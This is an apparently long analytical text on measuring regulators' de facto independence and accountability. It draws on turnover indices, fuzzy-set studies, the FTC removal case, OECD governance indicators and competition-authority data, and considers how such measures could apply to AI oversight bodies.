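VUL has a clearer rationale than TOR. A head who leaves soon after an election may have been pushed out, may have felt that the new government should choose its own head, or may have had a term designed to end then. In all three cases, the post looks like one the government gets to fill. TOR is cruder because heads also leave to retire or to take better-paid jobs.

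Researchers can't simply count dismissals instead, because most heads who lose favour resign first or fail to get a second term. Three years after Labour came to power in Britain in 1997, for example, ministers declined to reappoint Bridgeman, the head of the Office of Fair Trading. One explanation, from a newspaper report that Hanretty and Koop quote, is that Bridgeman had refused politically inspired demands for inquiries. VUL doesn't count this departure because it came far too late, and TOR reflects it only as a somewhat shorter average tenure.

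The two measures correlate only weakly, at 0.33, largely because many agencies have a VUL of zero. Some of these agencies score zero because they have existed during few changes of government. Most AI oversight bodies are too new for either measure to be very informative.

### Obedient heads and independent ones

A head who has served for fifteen years will have a low TOR whether they resisted ministers or obeyed them. Hanretty and Koop acknowledge this problem but have to assume that low turnover, other things being equal, always indicates independence.

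Hanretty and Koop defend the assumption by looking at the 26 heads in their data who served for twelve years or more. Eighteen of them ran agencies with a VUL of zero, which Hanretty and Koop take as a sign that they were not subservient. This is not very convincing, since a head who adapted to each new government would also survive every election. The biographies of the other eight are better evidence. Gordon Borrie ran the Office of Fair Trading for sixteen years, many of them under Conservative governments, and then entered the House of Lords as a Labour peer, which suggests he had not simply done what Conservative ministers wanted. Valfrid Paulsson, the longest-serving head in the sample, ran Sweden's environmental regulator and successfully opposed a Social Democratic government's plan to dam a river. But these few biographies do not show whether the assumption holds for the other 295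 heads.

Hanretty and Koop also report that their measure correlates at 0.67 with the share of heads who left before two-thirds of their term was over. This makes it less likely that TOR merely reflects how long people in a given country tend to stay in their jobs. But the correlation doesn't help distinguish obedient heads from independent ones, because obedient heads don't leave early either.

A legal safeguard can also worsen a regulator's TOR. Gilardi's index gives full marks to a law that rules out a second term for the head. But if the single term lasts five years, TOR is at least 0.20, slightly worse than the average. If the law lets the minister renew the term and the minister does so three times, TOR is 0.05, equal to the best value in the sample.

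### Maggetti's sixteen regulators

Another approach is to study each agency closely and look for several signs of influence. Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, did this for sixteen West European regulators and scored their independence from politicians separately from their independence from the firms they regulate.

Gilardi and Maggetti list seven indicators of an agency's independence from politicians: how often people move between the agency and politics, how often the two sides are in contact, how much politicians influence the budget, how much they influence the internal organisation, whether nominations follow party lines, political vulnerability, and outside influence on regulation. Their indicators of independence from firms also cover job moves, contacts and outside influence on regulation, but the others are whether the agency's budget and organisation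 are adequate for its work and what professional activities its chair and board members have.

These indicators are more likely to detect an obedient long-serving head, because party ties and frequent contacts would count against the agency even if nobody ever left. They can still mislead, since a regulator may telephone a ministry often to argue with it. They are also hard to collect, and Hanretty and Koop turned to TOR and VUL because they thought it exceedingly complex to produce comparable scores of this kind for enough agencies to allow statistical analysis.

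Maggetti used fuzzy-set analysis instead of ordinary statistics because there were only sixteen cases. In a fuzzy set, each agency has a degree of membership between 0 and 1, rather than being simply in or out. For example, a regulator could have a membership of 0.7 in the set of "formally independent agencies" and 0.3 in the set of "agencies independent in practice".

The researcher then compares each agency's membership in the first set, formally independent agencies, with its membership in the second, agencies independent in practice. Formal independence is sufficient for independence in practice if no agency has a higher membership in the first set than in the second, so an agency with 0.7 and 0.3 counts against sufficiency. It is necessary if no agency has a higher membership in the second set than in the first, so an agency with 0.4 and 0.7 counts against necessity. An agency's membership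 in a combination such as "formally independent and facing many veto players" is the lower of its two separate memberships. If "or" replaces "and", it is the higher.

Maggetti found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Besides Sweden's financial regulator and Germany's BaFin, the mismatches included the Dutch telecoms regulator, which was less independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's competition authority, which was more so. Gilardi and Maggetti associate high independence from politicians with older agencies, or with high formal independence combined with several veto players. Agencies active in European networks of regulators were the most independent of industry, perhaps because foreign colleagues gave them expertise and allies.

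The law may still have an effect, just as smoking causes most lung cancers although it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the disease. The correlation across the sixteen agencies is weakly positive, but with so few agencies the true effect could be zero, large, or somewhat negative.

The fuzzy-set result also depends on the researcher's choice to treat a formal score of 0.6 and a practical score of 0.6 as equal amounts of independence, even though the two scales are different. A stricter standard for independence in practice would lower the practical scores, making formal independence look more necessary and less sufficient.

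### Why the raw correlation is close to zero

Hanretty and Koop had data on 87 agencies, enough to run the regressions that Maggetti could not. They measured formal independence with Gilardi's data, rescored using the weights from their latent trait model. Its raw correlation with independence in practice was 0.03. The correlation was also 0.03 for TOR alone, and −0.08 for VUL alone. On these figures, a researcher could not predict from an agency's statute how often its heads leave or whether they leave after elections.

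They then controlled for the number of veto players and for the rule of law, measured with a World Bank index. Veto players should matter because punishing a regulator is harder when coalition partners have to agree. Politicians who are used to accepting court decisions should also tend to accept those of regulators, which often act rather like courts.

With these controls, formal independence had a small but statistically significant positive effect. A one-standard-deviation increase raised independence in practice by about 0.2, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.82. A similar increase in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had by far the largest effect. Based on the published coefficients, that effect was about 0.5, and the effect of veto players was about as large as that of formal independence.

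Both results can be true, as four invented agencies show:

| Agency | Rule of law in its country | Formal independence | Independence in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| B | Strong | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| C | Weak | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| D | Weak | 0.6 | 1.2 |

In each country, the agency that scores 0.2 higher on formal independence also scores 0.2 higher on independence in practice, which is close to the effect Hanretty and Koop estimated. Across all four agencies the correlation is exactly zero, because the agencies with the most legal protection are in the country where the rule of law is weaker.

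Real countries seem to differ in a similar way. Gilardi and Maggetti report that the median regulator scores below 0.3 on formal independence in Germany and Austria, but above 0.6 in Italy and Ireland. Formal independence also tends to be lower in countries with many veto players, where regulators are freer in practice. Ireland does not fit a simple pattern of weak legal traditions going with high formal independence, but even a weak tendency of this kind could cancel the benefit of the agencies' statutes. If agencies with one standard deviation more formal independence were in countries whose rule-of-law score was 0.17 lower on average, which is less than half a standard deviation, that difference alone would cancel it.

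The conclusion that the law matters therefore depends on the controls, which call for caution. The rule-of-law score is the same for every agency in a country, so it has only seventeen different values, and it may be a proxy for something else that varies between the same countries, such as a tradition of rewarding party supporters with public jobs. The result is also sensitive to the six-month window. When Hanretty and Koop counted new heads who arrived within nine or twelve months of a change of government, the results were largely similar, but the effect of formal independence was no longer significant even at the 10% level. The effect held when they used Gilardi's original scores instead of their own.

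Two other explanations got little support. Hanretty and Koop expected politicians to interfere more in policy areas they care about, but found no sign of this. Their measure was rough, since it gave every agency the political importance of the ministry it was linked to. They also tested the idea that regulators are more independent of politicians in countries where business and government cooperate closely, because an agency that depends on industry cannot also serve ministers. Agency heads stayed in office longer in such countries, but the combined measure of independence was no higher.

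### The Greek and German financial regulators

The difference between Greece and Germany suggests how much a better statute can achieve. After the Greek election of March 2004, the new government replaced the entire board of the Hellenic Capital Markets Commission and appointed a new head. Prosecutors later charged the previous head, who was married to a minister in the old government, with negligence. This was the only one of five changes of government that led to a new head, so VUL was just 0.20, but turnover was above average. On Hanretty and Koop's scale, the commission was almost 2.25 points less independent than Germany's BaFin.

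Statutory reform alone could not have closed this gap. Raising a regulator from the lowest formal independence in the sample to the highest would add only about 1.0 to its expected score. Moving from the weakest rule of law in the sample to the strongest would add about 1.6, which is not enough either. Hanretty and Koop calculate that Greece's regulator would overtake BaFin only if Greece became as law-abiding as Norway and also gave the regulator the third-highest formal independence in the sample.

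Hanretty and Koop still call their findings optimistic, because a parliament can rewrite a statute in one session but has no simple way to improve the rule of law. That is fair as advice to legislators, who have to work with the tools available. The findings are less encouraging for anyone who hopes to judge a regulator by its statute, since BaFin reached its high score without much legal protection. BaFin's score is also limited evidence, because the agency dates only from 2002 and had had very few heads when they collected their data.

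### Secure posts for political allies

A law that protects an agency's head from dismissal makes the choice of head more important. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2015) tested whether politicians respond by appointing their allies. The study covers about 700 senior appointments to more than 100 regulators in sixteen West European countries between 1996 and 2013. It counts appointees as allies if they had, for example, held office for a governing party, stood as its candidate, worked for its politicians or joined it.

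Allies of the government made up 14% of appointees in the fifth whose agencies had the least formal independence, and 35% in the fifth whose agencies had the most. After controls for country, agency size, the rule of law and other factors, the estimated chance that an appointee was an ally rose from 3% at agencies with no formal independence to 26% at those with the most. Chief executives were much more likely to be allies than deputies or board members were.

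The pattern suggests that ministers who cannot give a regulator orders try to appoint someone who will do what they want without being told. It also fits Hanretty and Koop's earlier finding that agencies whose leaders are appointed by the executive tend to have more of the other legal protections. A party tie does not prove obedience, and a former minister may have enough standing to defy a current one. Even so, the finding is a problem for TOR and VUL, because a loyal supporter given a long and secure term may stay in office through the next two elections, which would make the agency look independent on both measures.

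The law appears to protect the people who hold the posts. In earlier work, Ennser-Jedenastik found that agency heads with ties to opposition parties were less likely to keep their posts at agencies with little formal independence, whereas strong formal independence protected them. A statute may therefore stop a new government from removing its predecessor's appointees but do little to keep either government's politics out of the agency. An index of independence could capture this by measuring party ties as well as turnover. *Are regulatory agencies independent in practice?*, a study of board members in Spain, examines both members' political and social connections and their security in office.

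### The Federal Trade Commission after 2025

The United States has severely tested whether a high formal score means independence in practice. Koop and Hanretty's *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* gives the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statute a score of 1.52 for 2004 to 2014, the fifth-highest among the competition authorities it covers. Germany's Federal Cartel Office scored −1.44. The FTC's five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the statute lets the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

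The Regulatory Review's *When is an Independent Agency Independent?* (2025) recounts that President Trump signed an executive order on 18 February 2025 that placed new limits on independent agencies. A month later he removed the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) records that he claimed none of the statute's grounds for removal. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that the Constitution gave him the authority to remove them.

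Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement on 17 July 2025. The appeals court refused to suspend the order because the Supreme Court's 1935 precedent concerned the same agency and the same clause. The Supreme Court suspended the order on 22 September and agreed to hear the case. The BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* quotes Justice Elena Kagan's warning in dissent that the president might now end the agencies' "bipartisanship and independence".

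The final ruling overturned the 1935 precedent. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove at will any officer who uses some of it, so that these officers remain accountable to him. Accountability in this sense means being under the president's control, not having to explain decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the dissenting justices replied that the Constitution does not mention removal in this context and that the ruling unsettles more than a century of practice. The judges therefore disagreed about whether the president had broken the law or the law itself was unconstitutional, so it is not obvious how a rule-of-law index should count the episode.

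The FTC's formal score would have stayed the same during the fifteen months between the removals and the ruling. Correcting it now makes little difference on Gilardi's index because the dismissal items carry so little weight. The seven-year terms still earn 0.80 each, although a president can end them on any day. Adding up the items treats each legal protection as if it worked alone, but a long term adds very little independence without protection from dismissal.

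TOR and VUL would also have missed the removals, because both measures cover only the head of the agency, and Slaughter and Bedoya were ordinary commissioners. The FTC did get a new chair on Trump's first day in office, but the statute lets the president choose the chair from among the commissioners. The previous chair resigned soon afterwards, as is customary. This custom gives the FTC a high VUL even when every commissioner's seat is secure.

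The ruling may make turnover an even worse guide to independence. Commissioners who know that the president can dismiss them have a reason to avoid provoking him, so he may need to dismiss fewer of them, and turnover could fall because they are no longer independent. The ruling may also have reduced independence less than the change in the law suggests. The law firm Weil notes that the White House had significant influence over the FTC's priorities before the ruling, and that the old protection may mainly have given commissioners from the party out of power a voice.

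According to the Congressional Research Service, President Trump has dismissed dozens of officials with similar protection since January 2025, and he can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of commissions at will. The Court's reasoning depends on what an agency can do to private parties. It counted issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies as executive power, and left open whether Congress can protect the heads of bodies that have no such power. If Congress set up a commission that could block the release of an AI model, the president could probably dismiss its members at will. Members of a body that only studied models and published advice might still be protected.

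Congress can also limit a president's influence by requiring Senate approval of appointees, a minimum number of members before a commission acts, or more than a simple majority for its decisions. But the last two can stop a commission from acting at all, which would be a serious drawback for a regulator that has to respond quickly to a dangerous model.

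## The OECD's indicators on the governance of regulators

The OECD's Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators give each agency three scores, for independence, accountability and scope of action, which is the OECD's term for an agency's powers. The scores are based on a long questionnaire that the OECD sent out in 2013, 2018 and 2023 about the agencies that regulate energy, telecoms, transport and, from 2018, water. The questionnaire covers how a regulator works from day to day, such as whether it lets the public comment on a decision before making it. Statutes and career dates show little about these practices.

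### From principles to questions

The OECD took its questions from the best practice principles for regulators that it published in 2014. Koske, Naru and colleagues (2016) list seven principles in *Regulatory Management Practices in OECD Countries* and explain how they used them to build the first edition of the indicators. A regulator should have a clear role, protection from undue influence, a governing body suited to its work, and enough funding from a source that does not influence its decisions. It should also account for what it does, consult the people it affects and evaluate its own performance.

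These principles describe a well-run regulator, which is not quite the same as an independent one. The OECD wants elected governments to set long-term priorities and then keep out of individual cases, and the 2013 scoring reflected this. A regulator got the best mark on long-term strategic guidance if the government could give guidance but had to publish it. A regulator that received no guidance got the worst mark, as did one that took its strategy from ministers in private. Someone measuring insulation from politicians would put those last two regulators at opposite ends of the scale.

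Australia's energy regulator is an example of how published guidance can work. Koske and colleagues describe how the national and regional governments publish a statement of what they expect. The regulator replies each year with a statement of intent that contains its performance indicators, and then reports its results against them.

The 2013 scoring of rules on jobs after leaving office followed similar reasoning. The best mark went to rules that let a former agency head work for the government or the industry after a waiting period or with permission. A complete ban got a middling mark, and having no restrictions got the worst. Koske and colleagues say concern about the "revolving door" has to be balanced against the need to attract competent people. This difficulty is acute for AI oversight bodies, since many of the people who can test advanced models have worked for the developers or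 could easily do so.

### How the OECD arrives at a score

Governments answered the first questionnaire, and officials checked the data at least three times. By 2018 regulators were answering too, and OECD staff reviewed the replies. According to the OECD's *Government at a Glance 2025* (2025), reviewers for the 2023 edition compared the answers with legislation, websites and reports where available, and contacted respondents about misunderstandings and inconsistencies.

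The 2013 scores covered only what the law required. In 2018 the OECD revised the questionnaire to include practical arrangements as well. The OECD's *The governance of sector regulators*, which reports the 2018 results, describes questions such as these:

| Component | Sample question | Law or practice |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Who can dismiss the agency's leaders, and on what grounds? | Law |
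| Independence | If companies pay fees to the regulator, who sets the level? | Mostly law |
| Independence | Does the regulator receive government guidance on individual cases? | Both |
| Accountability | Must the regulator report regularly on its activities? | Law |
| Accountability | Does the regulator publish draft decisions and collect comments on them? | Practice |
| Accountability | Does the regulator collect and publish information on the quality of its own decision-making? | Practice |
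| Scope of action | Does the regulator set prices, alone or with another body? | Law |
| Scope of action | Does the regulator take final decisions in disputes between companies? | Law |

Adding questions about practice may have changed some countries' scores considerably. In 2013 Australia scored worse than the OECD average in every sector, which Koske and colleagues attributed to its reliance on custom instead of written rules. In the 2018 results, Australian regulators were above the average for accountability in all five sectors, and above or close to it for independence. Other questions changed too, so the new questions about practice may not explain the whole improvement.

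The OECD scores each answer from 0 to 6 and averages the scores with equal weights. In the 2013 and 2018 editions, 0 was the best score and 6 the worst. The OECD reversed the scale in the 2023 edition, so 6 is now the best, and restated the 2018 scores to match. The 2018 average for independence now appears as 4.11, which would have been 1.89 on the original scale if the OECD changed nothing else.

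The OECD says it uses equal weights to avoid imposing judgements about which elements matter most, but concedes that equal weighting is still a form of weighting. For example, the 2013 independence score had three parts, each worth a third: the regulator's relationship with the executive, its staff, and its budget. The staff part contained seven questions. The budget part contained only one, on whether the regulator got more than 70% of its money from a single source, so that question counted as much as the seven staff questions combined.

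The single budget question could therefore move the independence score by two points out of six, compared with only 0.29 for the question on how the government could dismiss the agency's head. A government could have raised its score about seven times as much by mixing its regulator's funding as by giving the courts the power of dismissal.

Germany's Federal Network Agency was one of the few regulators with mixed funding in 2013, and it also had the best independence score in electricity, gas and telecoms. The 2018 questionnaire dropped the direct question about mixed funding and included questions about who set the fees and who proposed the budget. Germany's scores in energy and telecoms were then slightly below the OECD average. The agency's reputation as a model of independence thus owed much to one question, though other questions had also changed.

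Statistical weighting is an alternative here, as it was for Gilardi's index. The OECD reports that Brousseau and Gonzalez-Regalado, of Université Paris Dauphine, analysed which answers in the same database went together and found four dimensions: independence from government, scrutiny of the regulator, its ability to monitor the market, and its ability to monitor companies. Between 2013 and 2018, electricity prices in the European Union fell more on average in countries where scrutiny of the energy regulator by parliament, the courts and the public had increased. The OECD calls these results preliminary, and they do not show that the scrutiny lowered prices.

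### What changed between 2018 and 2023

*The 2023 Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators* (Van Langen, Prieto La Noire et al., 2025) covers 149 regulators of energy, telecoms (which the OECD calls e-communications), rail, air transport and water in 42 countries. *Government at a Glance 2025* covers slightly fewer, 144 in 40 countries. The 2023 edition is the first that the OECD considers comparable with the one before, because the questionnaire changed too much between 2013 and 2018 to compare those editions.

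The averages below come from the OECD and include only regulators in OECD countries with data for both years. Higher scores are better.

| Sector | Independence, 2018 | Independence, 2023 | Accountability, 2018 | Accountability, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 4.36 | 4.36 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Telecoms | 4.24 | 4.30 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Rail | 4.05 | 4.10 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Air transport | 3.67 | 3.70 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
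| Water | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| All sectors | 4.11 | 4.14 | 4.3 | 4.4 |

Independence rose by only 0.03 in five years. Under the 2013 weights, a rise of roughly that size would result if about one regulator in ten changed its answer to one of the seven staff questions from the worst to the best. Accountability rose five times as much, from 4.29 to 4.44, but this is still a small change on a six-point scale.

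Air transport regulators had the lowest scores on both measures. Only half of those in OECD countries were legally independent in 2018, compared with 87% of energy regulators. Air transport also had the largest rise in average accountability score, from 3.74 to 4.01, but France (2.2 to 5.0) and Greece (1.9 to 3.6) account for more than half of it. Scores did not change in about half of the thirty countries with data for both years. A rise in the average can therefore reflect reorganisations by a couple of governments rather than a general trend.

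The OECD says regulators' arrangements could still improve, for example in how leaders are chosen. Independent panels take part in nominations at only 46% of regulators. In telecoms, where independence scores are above average, governments nominate the leaders of 59% of regulators without such a panel.

Formal safeguards may be a poor guide to practice, as the scores of individual countries illustrate. Among energy regulators in 2023, Italy's had the highest independence score, 5.6, and Greece's had 5.2. Norway's had 3.6 and Sweden's 3.1. This looks much like the pattern in Gilardi's index, where regulators often have the most legal protection in countries where politicians are least used to leaving them alone. The OECD's *governance indicators* page describes the independence score as an attempt to measure aspects of de facto independence. But if Hanretty and Koop are right about the importance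 of the rule of law, a measure of independence in practice should put Norway above Greece. The score's questions on practice do not seem to have been enough to do so.

### Three scores instead of one

The clearest advantage of the OECD's design over Gilardi's is that it scores powers separately, so Koske and colleagues could test whether independent regulators have fewer of them. In telecoms, rail, air transport and ports, they found that regulators inside ministries nearly always carried out more activities than independent ones. They describe this as a drawback of independence. A government may be willing to make an agency independent only after keeping some of the important decisions for itself.

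The OECD scores accountability separately from independence. An agency that answers to parliament can lose points in Gilardi's index, but under the OECD's method this raises its accountability score and does not affect its independence score, so an agency can score well on both.

The three scores are not completely separate, however. In the 2013 edition, a regulator improved its accountability score if it could issue new regulations without anyone's approval, which is closer to independence or power than to accountability. Its legal status as an independent body also counted towards its scope of action score. Such overlaps can make the three scores rise and fall together even when the underlying qualities do not, which matters to anyone correlating them.

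The OECD also covers influence from industry, which the indices based on statutes largely omit. It asks about leaders' previous jobs, their outside posts and their moves into the industry after leaving office. On the 2013 funding question, dependence on companies' fees scored as badly as dependence on the state budget, whereas Gilardi gave full marks for fees.

Unlike Maggetti, the OECD does not separate government influence from industry influence. Several questions cover jobs in "the government and/or the regulated sector" together. The 2018 questionnaire offered two answers on whom the regulator is directly accountable to: parliament, or "government or representatives from the regulated industry". An agency that answers to a minister gets the same mark as one that answers to the companies it regulates. This is a serious defect for AI, because protecting a body from ministers may call for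 different rules than protecting it from developers.

### Relying on what officials report

An OECD reviewer can look up a dismissal clause, but would find it much harder to check an answer about whether ministers intervene in individual cases, because the only people who know are those who fill in the questionnaire. Governments and regulators both have reasons to deny it, since a ministry may not want to admit to interfering and a regulator's decisions may be easier to challenge if it admits to having given way.

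Even so, officials do give unflattering answers. In 2019 the OECD put its questions to twelve energy regulators in French-speaking African countries. Although 83% of them were independent authorities, more than half reported that the government could direct them on individual cases. Two OECD analysts report in The Regulatory Review's *Building Independent and Accountable Regulators* that 23% of regulators in the main 2018 survey can receive government guidance on individual decisions, and 37% on their work programmes. These answers mostly concern influence that the rules openly allow, and officials may be less frank about forbidden influence.

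Correct answers can still produce a score that misses limits on a regulator's independence. In a note under its charts of independence and accountability scores for 2018, the OECD said that Spain's competition and markets regulator needs approval from various ministries for essential decisions on hiring permanent staff and on spending the money it already has. The regulator also cannot change its own organisation without a legal act by the government. Yet its independence score in energy was 4.4, exactly the OECD average, and the score alone does not show that ministries could leave the agency short of staff.

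The OECD developed the principles and indicators with its Network of Economic Regulators, a forum of senior officials from the agencies being assessed. These officials know which questions make sense and where interference tends to happen, but they may also favour a standard that their own agencies come close to meeting, and be slow to propose questions about, say, whether regulators are too friendly with companies. A high score is best read as a sign that a regulator's arrangements match the OECD's idea of good practice. The OECD itself says that research on whether this practice produces better regulation is in its infancy.

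### Safety regulators and the United States

The OECD's indicators cover only economic regulators, meaning bodies that set prices or try to make markets work better. Koske and colleagues explicitly left out regulators that deal only with health, safety or the environment. An AI safety institute has more in common with the excluded bodies, so the averages for energy or telecoms regulators are a doubtful benchmark for it. Averages for regulators of medicines, nuclear power or aircraft safety would be a better benchmark, but the OECD has not published any.

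American coverage is also poor. The United States was the only OECD member that did not answer the 2013 questions on regulators. The first results for 2018, in *The 2018 Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators*, covered 130 regulators in 38 countries. A later version, with 163 regulators in 47 countries, included the United States, with data on water supplied by utility commissions from New York and Texas. The OECD's table of scores for 2018 and 2023 has no row for the United States, Hungary or the Netherlands. Anyone who scored the American AI testing centre with the OECD's questions would have no American regulators in that table to compare it with, and would do better to use Selin's data for the comparison.

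### Adapting the questions to AI

Most of the questions on independence would suit an AI oversight body with little change. They include who appoints and dismisses its head, whether ministers can guide its work programme or individual cases, where its money comes from and when its staff can go to work for a developer. The accountability questions mostly carry over, including those on annual reports, published decisions, public consultation and running costs. The OECD also asks regulators for performance information, such as the number of inspections and whether they finish planned work on time. An AI body could report how many models it tested and how long the tests took. The OECD's questions about network faults and levels of competition would be much less relevant.

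The scope of action questions reflect the design of a utility regulator. Five of the thirteen items in the 2013 edition concern setting prices, doing research to set them, approving contracts between companies, mediating disputes between companies and making the final decision in those disputes. An AI regulator would rarely need any of these powers. If it lacked all five and got full marks on the other eight, it would score only 3.7 out of 6 on the current scale.

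The same list has no item on testing a product before its release, and only the item on issuing and revoking licences comes close to the power to stop a release. It does include the power to compel companies to provide information, which is one of the most important powers an AI body could have, but because the items are weighted equally, this counts for no more than the power to approve contracts. A scorer would have to drop the irrelevant items and add new ones, and the result would no longer be comparable with the OECD's own scores.

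A few questions could be applied to AI oversight bodies but would give misleading results. In the 2013 edition, a regulator got the best mark for independence if no body other than a court could overturn its decisions. A technical institute that only tests models and gives advice makes no binding decisions, so a scorer could answer "none" and give it full marks. Asking who can stop the institute from testing a model or publishing its findings would be more informative.

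## Whether independence and accountability trade off

Researchers who score independence and accountability separately find little sign that regulators become less independent when they have to answer for more of what they do. Some of the apparent evidence for a trade-off comes from how the indices are built, because some subtract points for accountability duties that others reward. But researchers have not clearly shown that accountability makes regulators work better.

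### How the scoring creates a conflict

Gilardi's index has one item on an agency's duties to the government and another on its duties to parliament. On each, an agency gets 1.00 if it has no duties, 0.67 if it presents an annual report for information only, 0.33 if the report needs approval, and 0.00 if it is "fully accountable", which the index does not define further. Each item has a weight of 0.05 in the total, so an agency that goes from having no duties to being fully accountable to both loses

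2 × 1.00 × 0.05 = 0.10

This scoring can make independence and accountability look opposed even when nothing else connects them. The independence scores of the 27 separate agencies in Gilardi's first study have a standard deviation of about 0.13. Suppose that, in a group with the same spread, half the agencies had no reporting duties and half were fully accountable, but the halves were otherwise alike. The scoring alone would produce a correlation of about −0.37 between accountability and independence. If the second half only had to send annual reports for information, the correlation would be about −0.12.

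Another index counts the same duties as an advantage. *Measuring independence* (Irion and Ledger, 2013) describes this tool, which ranks broadcasting regulators and came out of INDIREG, a study for the European Commission. It has five dimensions, each worth up to 100 points: status and powers, financial autonomy, autonomy of decision-makers, knowledge, and accountability and transparency. The law and the regulator's practice are scored separately.

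If a law requires a regulator to submit an annual report for parliament's approval, the regulator's total score on Gilardi's index is 0.03 lower than if it had no duty to parliament. On the INDIREG tool, the same law adds 9 points because the regulator must report to a public body and 16 because an elected body can control it after the fact. Together, these make up a quarter of all the points for accountability and transparency.

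Irion and Ledger acknowledge that accountability follows a different logic from the other four dimensions. High scores on those four mean that the regulator can resist outside influence, while a high accountability score means that the law provides routes for influence to balance the regulator's autonomy. The tool shows the results on a chart with five axes and no overall total, so accountability is not added to the other scores.

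In the tool's questions about practice, a regulator gets 9 points if no elected body has refused to approve its report in the past five years. The regulator also earns points if parliament has the power to refuse its report, so it loses points when parliament uses a power that it was rewarded for being subject to. This makes sense if a refusal shows that the regulator behaved badly, but it may only show that parliament scrutinised the report.

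### Accountability as control or as explanation

These scoring choices reflect a disagreement about what accountability is. Many scholars treat it as a form of control. Scott's *Accountability in the Regulatory State* says accountability is debated so much because it is difficult to balance the autonomy of those who exercise public power with appropriate control. The US Supreme Court's majority took a strong version of this view in its 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission. If accountability is simply control, it reduces independence by definition, and no data could show otherwise.

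Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, argues that a regulator can be free of direct political control and still be accountable to the public. American agencies have to give reasons for their decisions, hold hearings, answer to Congress and defend their rules in court, where a judge can demand a better explanation without taking over the agency's policy. The courts made these duties stricter as environmental and safety regulation grew in the 1960s and 1970s, requiring agencies to produce much fuller records and findings to support new rules.

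In Majone's account, European regulators were both less independent and less accountable than American ones. Britain's utility regulators answered to Parliament in theory, but Parliament did not supervise them systematically. The regulators also had a legal incentive not to explain their decisions, because courts found it hard to review decisions given without reasons. Ministers kept powers they could use to pressure regulators in private. The first head of the National Rivers Authority, which regulated water pollution, allegedly resigned because a minister had pressed for lenient treatment of a textile firm near the minister's constituency.

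Cases like this suggest why accountability might protect independence. A regulator that has to publish its reasons for giving one firm a lenient permit cannot easily write that a minister asked for it, and can tell the minister so. However, Majone relies on a small number of cases from a few countries. His list of tools politicians can use to keep agencies accountable also includes appointing key staff and controlling budgets, which politicians can use to control an agency too. Whether accountability and independence support each other must therefore depend on which tools politicians use.

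Koop and Hanretty distinguish independence from accountability by timing in *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*. They define independence as limits on politicians' opportunities to influence an agency's decisions before it makes them, and accountability as politicians' ability to demand information and explanations afterwards.

Duties to get approval are a good test of both views:

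| Duty | What politicians can do | Effect on independence | Effect on accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send in a report on the past year for information | Ask questions and criticise | Little or none | Increases it |
| Get the report on the past year approved | Reject it, but not undo the decisions in it | Small, unless rejection has further consequences | Increases it |
| Get next year's work plan approved | Remove a project before it starts | Reduces it | Increases it only if the agency must explain the plan |
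| Get next year's budget approved | Refuse the money for a project | Reduces it | Increases it only if the agency must explain the budget |

The control view fits the last two duties well but exaggerates the effect of a report that nobody can veto. The explanation view fits the first duty well, but under it there is no reason to count a veto over next year's plan as accountability. For example, if an AI oversight body needed a minister's approval for its testing plan, the minister could quietly remove a model whose developer was about to announce a large investment. If the body instead had to tell parliament at the end of the year which models it had tested and why it had left others out, it would be more accountable and would still choose its own tests.

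Koop and Hanretty's measure is inconsistent with their definitions. Four of their eleven accountability items concern annual plans and budgets, and the highest-scoring answer on each is that the agency needs approval. A minister's veto over next year's plan therefore counts as the fullest form of accountability, although it lets the minister influence the agency before it acts. Their model also uses the same 1.4-point gap between submitting a document and needing approval for it, whether the document is a plan for next year or a report on the last one.

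Even duties that apply only after a decision can affect it. An agency head who expects a hostile hearing may avoid the decision that would cause it. Koop and Hanretty accept that politics can return "via the back door" in this way. Separating duties to explain from requirements for approval is still useful, because an agency head can ignore the prospect of criticism but cannot spend money that parliament has refused.

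### Competition authorities in thirty countries

Koop and Hanretty's 2018 article is the most direct test of how independence and accountability relate to each other and to the quality of a regulator's work. Either Koop or Hanretty, with a research assistant, coded the statutes of competition authorities on eighteen independence items and eleven accountability items, and a latent trait model turned each set into a score. The accountability items, mostly taken from Koop's earlier work, cover whether the agency must send information, plans, budgets, activity reports and financial reports to the government and to parliament, and whether parliament can summon the agency's head.

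The two scores had a correlation of −0.16, which was not statistically significant. With only 31 authorities in the calculation, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.2, so the result does not rule out a moderate trade-off. It does rule out the idea that independence and accountability are opposite ends of one scale. The authorities include examples of every combination:

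| Authority | Independence | Accountability | Last quality rating in the period (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, National Markets and Competition Commission | 1.56 | 1.38 | 4 |
| Japan, Fair Trade Commission | 1.31 | −1.40 | 4.5 |
| Slovakia, Antimonopoly Office | −1.39 | 1.20 | 2 |
| Germany, Federal Cartel Office | −1.44 | −0.99 | 5 |
| Israel, Antitrust Authority | −1.39 | −1.80 | 3 |

The quality ratings come from the *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication that gives authorities one to five stars each year. Koop and Hanretty used the ratings for 2005 to 2014, a total of 315 yearly observations. They expected independence to improve an authority's work by letting it use its expertise and take a longer view. They also expected accountability to help, because people who must explain how they use power are less likely to abuse it, and because psychologists have found that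 people process information more carefully when they expect to justify their judgements.

Third, they expected accountability to make independence more useful. An authority that politicians cannot easily influence may become lazy as well as impartial. It might investigate complaints superficially or waste money. Having to explain itself could discourage this.

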